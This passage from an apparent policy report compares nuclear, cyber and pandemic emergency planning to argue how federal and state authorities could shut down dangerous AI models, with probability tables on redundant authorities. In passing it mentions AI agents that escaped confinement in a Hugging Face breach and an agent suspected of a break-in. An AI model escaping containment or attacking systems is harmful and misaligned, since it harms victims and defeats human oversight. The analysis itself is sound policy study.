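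Thornburgh called the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who told him no evacuation was necessary but people downwind should stay indoors for a while. The governor advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. Around midday, after speaking to Hendrie again, he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people within 15 miles of the plant left, although he had not advised most of them to go.

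Local officials were also unprepared. Their plans covered a five-mile radius, but by the weekend federal officials were discussing a 20-mile radius, which included about 650,000 people in six counties.

### Planning as a condition of running a reactor

President Jimmy Carter put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of reviewing emergency plans for the areas around reactors, and in 1980 the NRC adopted new rules. An operator now gets a license only if the NRC finds reasonable assurance that the authorities can and will protect the public in an accident. The plans cover about ten miles around a plant for airborne radiation and about 50 miles for contaminated food and water. In an emergency they work like this:

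1. The operator classifies the event on a scale of four levels, from an unusual event to a general emergency.
2. It notifies state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring the emergency.
3. It recommends what the public should do, for example whether to shelter or evacuate.
4. State or local officials decide, and warn residents with sirens and broadcasts.
5. The NRC monitors the operator and advises the state.

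The governments and the operator must also rehearse the plan together at least every two years. These rules would have given everyone the same scale and contacts and made it clearer that federal advice was not binding, but they would not have stopped anyone from misreading the helicopter's measurement.

### The county that would not plan

The rules also gave local governments unexpected influence. The Long Island Lighting Company had nearly finished its Shoreham reactor in Suffolk County, New York, when the county legislature voted 15 to 1 in February 1983 that no plan could evacuate the area safely. Long Island is narrow, and many residents would have had to drive toward the plant to leave the island. The county refused to take part in emergency planning, and Governor Mario Cuomo backed it.

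The county had no power to regulate the reactor's safety, which is a federal responsibility, but it could decline to supply police and buses. The company wrote a plan that used its own employees instead. In 1985 a state court ruled that a private company could not take over police functions such as directing traffic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules in 1987 so that it could assume that local officials would do their best in a real accident, whatever they had said beforehand.

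Shoreham got its full-power license in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1 in exchange for higher electricity rates. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and never went into commercial operation. The county's refusal was one reason, but construction had also run far over budget, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had hardened public opinion. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across its border in New Hampshire, but the NRC licensed that reactor in 1990 and it has run ever since.

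A county's refusal to cooperate, as at Shoreham, would be much harder to justify for an AI model. A reactor mainly threatens the people who live near it, so it is reasonable for the plant to depend on their local government's help. A hosted model has users everywhere, and if its release required every county's cooperation, any one of more than 3,000 counties could block it nationwide.

The notification system would transfer better to AI. A developer could rate an incident on an agreed scale, alert a designated contact in every state and recommend protective steps, such as blocking an agent's traffic. California's frontier law gives developers 24 hours to report an incident even when lives are in imminent danger, while reactor operators have had to meet the 15-minute deadline for decades. But reactor operators classify events using instruments and thresholds agreed on in advance. An AI company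 may spend days working out whether its agent caused a break-in, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

### The national plan for cyberattacks

The federal government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016, after a directive from President Barack Obama. The plan divides responsibility among several organizations, with none in charge overall. The organization under attack keeps control of its network. The FBI leads the investigation of the attackers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps victims protect their systems, and intelligence agencies supply information about the threat. In a major incident the federal agencies form a coordination group, which can bring in states and companies. Governors can send their National Guard.

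The July 2025 cyberattack on Saint Paul, Minnesota, shows the division of work in practice. The date comes from *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025), the city's presentation to state legislators.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 22 | Federal agencies warn the public about Interlock, a ransomware group |
| July 25 | The city finds intruders using hijacked accounts on a backup server and disables the accounts |
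| July 26 | The city hires a private response firm |
| July 28 | The attackers try to encrypt city servers, and the city shuts down its whole network |
| July 29 | The mayor declares a local emergency, and the governor activates the National Guard |
| July 31 | The state sends the attack's warning signs to other governments across Minnesota |
| August 10–12 | More than 3,000 employees reset their passwords, most of them in person at an auditorium |
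| August 11 | The attackers publish stolen files after the city refuses to pay a ransom |
| August 14 | The National Guard finishes its mission |

St. Paul was hit by a cyberattack that Interlock, a ransomware gang, later claimed. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. City officials said they asked for the National Guard because the attack "exceeded both internal and commercial response capabilities," according to Comparitech's *Ransomware gang takes credit for St. Paul cyber attack* (2025). The governor first sent 13 specialists, according to Security Management, and nine more arrived on August 4. The specialists helped install security software on thousands of city devices and connect police and fire vehicles to a backup dispatch system. The FBI led the criminal investigation, and its reports helped state officials warn other cities.

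St. Paul kept 911 running and paid its employees on time. The city's presentation describes the recovery as swift, but by October 22, almost three months after the attack, it had restored only 75% of its systems, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025). In August the city stressed that the published files came from a parks department drive. It later reported that the attack had compromised sensitive personal information on nearly 15,000 people, according to teiss' *City of St. Paul reveals July 2025 cyber attack compromised data*.

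The governments cooperated fairly easily in Saint Paul because they all wanted the same thing and the city owned the network it had to shut down. In the hypothetical attack on Texas hospitals, the same plan would help the victims. But it gives no one the power to make an AI company suspend its model, and it has no procedure for settling a dispute between the governor and federal investigators over whether to leave the model on.

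### Federal help for state and local cyber defense in 2026

Federal support for state and local cyber defense had shrunk by the start of 2026. In 2021 Congress provided $1 billion for state and local cybersecurity over four years, ending in fiscal year 2025. The grant program entered 2026 on a temporary extension with no new multiyear funding, though states could still spend money they had already received.

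CISA also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center at the end of September 2025. The center, which warns state and local governments about attacks, now relies on membership fees. A city as large as Saint Paul can probably afford to join, but a rural county with one computer technician may not be able to. CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025.

The new federal clearinghouse for software flaws may help indirectly, but it does not replace people who can rebuild a city's network on site. If an AI system attacked many cities at once, they would compete for the same National Guard teams and private firms, much as states competed for ventilators in 2020.

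### Proposals for an AI emergency plan

Published proposals for an AI emergency plan mostly assign the work to federal agencies and AI companies. One of the most detailed, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), borrows from the rules that regulators wrote for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. It covers systems that AI companies use internally, so it would have applied to the agents behind the Hugging Face breach but not to Fable 5 after its release.

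The response part builds on a 2024 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and failures of a model's safety training. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handled the June 2026 export letter, would receive the reports, and CAISI would evaluate them. The two would pass each case to a standing group of specialists in a field such as cyberattacks or stolen models. Those groups would have measures ready, such as cutting off a system's network access, and would take extreme cases to the National Security Council in the White House.

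The plan also sets safety requirements before anything goes wrong, using three scores. One estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

*risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A powerful model in a sealed test environment has a reach near 0, so its score is low. Another score counts hours of expert testing, giving less weight to testers with less independence or access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours by a fully independent expert who can only send the model requests count as 20 hours. The third score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. A company with worrying scores would have to isolate the system, slow its deployment or pay for more audits.

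The reach score is weak because confinement can fail, as it did with the Hugging Face agents. Mehta partly addresses this by setting a minimum reach for very capable models and having officials recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes, but recalculating after an escape would be too late. The plan would also start as a voluntary pilot, because neither federal agency has a mandate to collect compulsory AI incident reports.

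States have no role in this chain of reporting and response. This is a little surprising because the plan is modeled on banking, where states charter and supervise many banks alongside federal regulators. A state official could sit in each specialist group, or the groups could pass on warning signs, as Minnesota did after the Saint Paul attack.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a similar gap, because its section on incident response gives governors and mayors no task. The plan asks the Commerce Department to help build AI into the work of incident response teams, tells CISA to update its response playbooks and proposes a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing AI threat warnings with critical industries. Yet many of the hospitals and water systems that would need those warnings belong to local governments.

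Governors have begun with state-level planning, as Virginia's order for a statewide response plan shows. A state can use such a plan to decide who protects its hospitals and who calls the company, but not which federal official must answer the governor's call or how soon.

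## When does decentralization help containment, and when does it hinder it?

A governor can plan for an AI emergency alone, but an order that shuts down a national product also affects people who cannot vote for that governor. Economists have long studied the related problem of which level of government should provide which services, and Wallace Oates gave the best-known answer in a 1972 book. If one town wants more flood protection than another, a national government that gives both the same amount will give one too little or the other too much. According to *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025), local choice does better only when people want different things and those who want the same things live near each other. Oates's theorem also assumes no spillovers and no economies of scale, which make a service cheaper to provide once for everybody.

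The case for decentralization is weaker when local decisions affect outsiders or when centralizing brings economies of scale, and both are often true of AI containment. A state that leaves a dangerous model running may expose people elsewhere to harm. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* recommends giving a service to the lowest level of government whose territory covers both its benefits and its costs. For a driverless car that blocks a fire engine in San Francisco, that could be the city. For a hosted model that hackers use across the country, it is at least the federal government. Economies of scale matter most in testing, because specialists are scarce and one good evaluation of a model is useful everywhere.

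Larger spillovers can make decentralization more attractive. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that this can happen where local governments would spend more on a public good than a central government would, because outsiders share the benefit. The frontier safety laws may be an example. California requires more of developers than Congress does, and the safety framework a company publishes to comply with California law is just as useful to readers in other states.

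### Learning from the states

*An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 1999) also discussed "laboratory federalism," the idea that states can try out policies and learn from each other. David Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) makes the fullest case for it in AI. He argues that nobody knows which AI rules work best, and that states can test several at once. He adds that a state bill with a real chance of passing makes companies show their position. In 2024 OpenAI, Microsoft and Google opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, although they had expressed support in Congress for government oversight.

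State experiments need boundaries, however. *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025) quotes technology policy expert Neil Chilson, who says, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." Grok's Minnesota-only restrictions suggest that states can contain some rules about how people use a model. Rules about training are harder to contain, and Rubenstein concedes that the strictest state could set the national standard, turning the state laboratories into "a single lab with multiple locations."

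States are also less independent of one another than the phrase "laboratories of democracy" implies. Interest groups promote the same bills in multiple states, and in 2025 one party controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in 38 states. One-party control can help a state legislate faster than Congress, but states run by the same party may also make the same mistakes.

### Why overlapping authority can be useful

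Governments have little time for policy experiments in an emergency, but when several hold similar powers, one can act if another fails. In a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review*, Martin Landau described a pilot who landed an airliner with a damaged rudder by using other parts of the plane. He argued that airliners are reliable because they are redundant. Government reformers have usually tried to eliminate such redundancy. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) uses the mathematician John von Neumann's work on unreliable components to explain Landau's case for redundancy: adding spares usually costs less than making every part perfect.

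Farnam Street quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with two separate brake circuits. If each fails one time in ten, both fail only one time in a hundred. The calculation requires that the circuits fail independently and that either one can stop the car.

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished public goods by how individual contributions combine. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when one searcher finds a missing child. Under a weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as when a river floods a town through the lowest section of its levee.

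### Five authorities and one AI system

Suppose five authorities each have a 60% chance of acting in time against a dangerous AI system, and they succeed or fail independently. If any one of them can stop the system, containment fails only when all five fail. The chance of that is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so containment succeeds about 99% of the time. If the same five authorities all have to act, the chance of success is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

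But authorities also make mistakes. Suppose each has a 5% chance of ordering a needless shutdown of a harmless system. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 50 authorities it would be 92%. Requiring some of them to agree reduces the risk:

| Authorities that must act | Chance of stopping a dangerous system | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99% | 23% |
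| Any two | 91% | 2% |
| Any three | 68% | 0.1% |
| All five | 8% | Almost zero |

These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often American officials would act in time. In the table, requiring two authorities to approve a shutdown instead of one would prevent about nine in ten needless shutdowns but would miss eight more dangerous systems in every hundred.

Whether one authority should be able to act alone depends on the harm. If half of the suspected systems are dangerous, letting one authority act alone is better only if missing a danger is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless shutdown. If only one in ten is dangerous, the ratio rises to about 24. An attack on hospitals could easily be that much worse than a needless shutdown, but a minor flaw in a chatbot's safeguards would not be. The EU's procedure partly avoids this dilemma by letting one country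 act first and having the others review the ban afterward.

### The unilateralist's curse

Needless shutdowns become more likely as more authorities gain the power to order one, even if every official is honest and careful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value to the common good and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so the most optimistic member decides for the group.

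If the action is actually harmful, each member has some chance *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of *N* members takes it is:

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If the action's true value is −1 and members' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each member has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four members and 58% with five.

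This argument applies well to publishing a dangerous model's weights. Many developers might be able to publish a comparable model, only one has to do it, and nobody can undo it. The argument applies less well to shutting down a hosted model, because officials can reverse the order. Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is milder for reversible actions, though group members may still waste effort undoing each other's decisions. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people often invoke the curse to stop others from doing something that might cause harm. In AI containment, a company could invoke it against a cautious regulator.

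Members of a group can reduce their bias toward acting by sharing their evidence first, or by each demanding stronger evidence when others could act too. In one version of the model, a member should act only if its estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. The group can also give the decision to one member. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, showed that even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias. They preferred deference to laws and institutions, which can put the decision in better hands.

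An act of Congress naming one official to order nationwide shutdowns would apply that remedy, but it would give up the backup that multiple authorities provide. With the probabilities above, a single authority would stop 60% of dangerous systems and 5% of harmless ones. Requiring any two of five authorities to agree on a shutdown would stop more of the dangerous systems and fewer of the harmless ones, provided that the authorities judge the evidence independently.

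### When every authority relies on the same company

Independence between authorities is hard to achieve, because much of the evidence about a hosted model comes from its developer. Suppose the developer warns all five authorities in time in 75% of cases, and each authority that gets a warning acts 80% of the time. Each authority's overall chance of acting is still 60%. But the chance that at least one acts is just under 75%, compared with 99% if they acted independently, and adding more authorities cannot raise it above 75%. The chance that all five act rises from 8% to 25%, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

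Shared information also weakens the protection against false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one misleading report reaches all five authorities, and that each has a 50% chance of believing it. Each still makes a mistake 5% of the time, but the chance that two or more order a needless shutdown is about 8%, compared with about 2% if their mistakes were independent. If the Fable 5 shutdown was a false alarm, having several more governments read Amazon's report might not have prevented it.

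In the Cruise case, the California DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, which shows the value of a second source of information. CAISI's own tests can provide a second source for AI models, as can reports from victims such as Hugging Face. Sending the same company report to a sixth office would add much less.

Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that backups can make a system less safe. He was writing about proposals to add guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists three dangers Sagan identified. One failure may disable several guards at once, guards may do less because they expect others to act, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of these hypotheses, including the one about shared failures.

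Governments might be especially tempted to leave the work to others when one authority's effort is enough. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found in experiments that people relied on others most under a best-shot rule and least under a weakest-link rule. In the five-authority example, if relying on the others cut each authority's chance of acting from 60% to 30%, at least one would still act 83% of the time. Five authorities would do worse than a single authority with a 60% chance only if each one's chance fell below about 17%. This fits Bunn's reply to Sagan, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, that these problems call for careful planning but do not show that extra guards bring no benefit.

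### Hosted and open-weight models

Stopping a hosted model is a best-shot task, meaning one authority's success is enough, but only if that authority can make the provider switch the model off for everyone. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, and California might be able to do the same to a company based there. Minnesota has less than 2% of the country's population, so an order limited to its residents would leave nearly all users with access. The order could still protect Minnesotans from a chatbot's lethal medical advice, but not from criminals who use the chatbot in another state.

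Stopping a published open-weight model is closer to a weakest-link task. If each of the 50 states independently had a 99% chance of removing every copy within its borders, the chance that all 50 succeeded would be only about 61%. Even then, one foreign country that hosts the files could undo the work. Bostrom and colleagues note that their argument also applies when any one member can spoil a joint effort, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto.

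Containment is usually partial, though. Removing an open-weight model's files from popular websites would keep some careless or unskilled people from getting them. A Texas hospital that repairs its software is safer whatever Ohio does, and Oates favored local decisions for this kind of local benefit. Divided authority makes it harder to stop an open-weight model from spreading, but it need not stop anyone from defending the likely targets.

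Before release, an open-weight model is more like a hosted one, because a single order to its developer could keep the weights private. That order would not stop rival developers from releasing their own models, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 during the week of the Fable 5 shutdown.

### Should only the federal government decide?

Bullock makes the strongest case for federal leadership. Besides the gap in expertise, he thinks only the federal government can realistically be trusted with the difficult national security work that advanced AI may soon require. *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum* (Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert, 2025) adds that states may be less able to resist pressure from AI companies, and that relying on states weakens American diplomacy on AI security. The narrowing of California's SB 53 supports the point about company pressure.

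Rubenstein replies that federal policy can be slow or unstable. Opponents can kill a bill at many points in Congress, and presidents can quickly reverse one another. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. State laws can keep some rules in place when the presidency changes hands, which is an advantage only if the rules are good.

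Rubenstein's earlier essay *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (Just Security, 2025) argues that decentralized government is also harder for industry to capture. Each state may be easier to influence than the federal government, as Kennedy and colleagues fear, but a company that wants to avoid every backup regulator has to influence all of them. This protection is weaker when the most important state is the developer's home state, because it has the most jobs and tax revenue to lose.

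Federal expertise does not have to mean exclusive federal power. Suppose the federal government acted in time against 90% of dangerous models, and a state acted in time against only half. If they acted independently, people in that state would be protected from 95% of dangerous models. A state order limited to its own residents would also limit the harm from a mistaken shutdown to them.

That arrangement would still be unequal. Rubenstein acknowledges that states with more technical expertise can protect their residents better than others, and that varying rules burden small companies most. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones," according to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. Differences among state rules matter less for a temporary order, which a company can carry out by blocking users in one state, than for rules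 about training.

### How far the pandemic comparison goes

COVID-19 is a useful comparison because American governments had to respond to a poorly understood danger that crossed their borders. A government that considers only its own residents will probably do too little about either a virus or a dangerous AI model. It also helps in both cases to have several governments that can act first, as the Bay Area counties did in 2020.

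However, stay-at-home orders depended on millions of people changing their behavior, whereas a hosted model stops running when the company hosting it obeys a shutdown order. Estimates of the harm from uncoordinated COVID-19 rules are therefore a poor guide to the harm from divided authority over a hosted model. An open-weight model is more like a virus, although its copies spread without physical contact.

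Distance mattered in the pandemic, as the Irish border showed. An attacker using AI can be as dangerous from another continent as from the next county, so an agreement between neighboring states would help less than in a pandemic. Agreements among the states where developers have their offices and data centers would be more useful.

Attackers can also look for the place with the loosest rules. Few people crossed county lines because of differences in stay-at-home orders in 2020, but a criminal who rents computers can move an entire operation to another state in minutes.

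States could also study the virus by testing their own residents, and universities could check the totals, but the best evidence about a hosted model may exist only in its provider's records. A crowded city and a remote county faced different risks from the same virus, but a hosted model will give much the same dangerous instructions in both, which weakens the case for letting each place set its own rules for the model itself.
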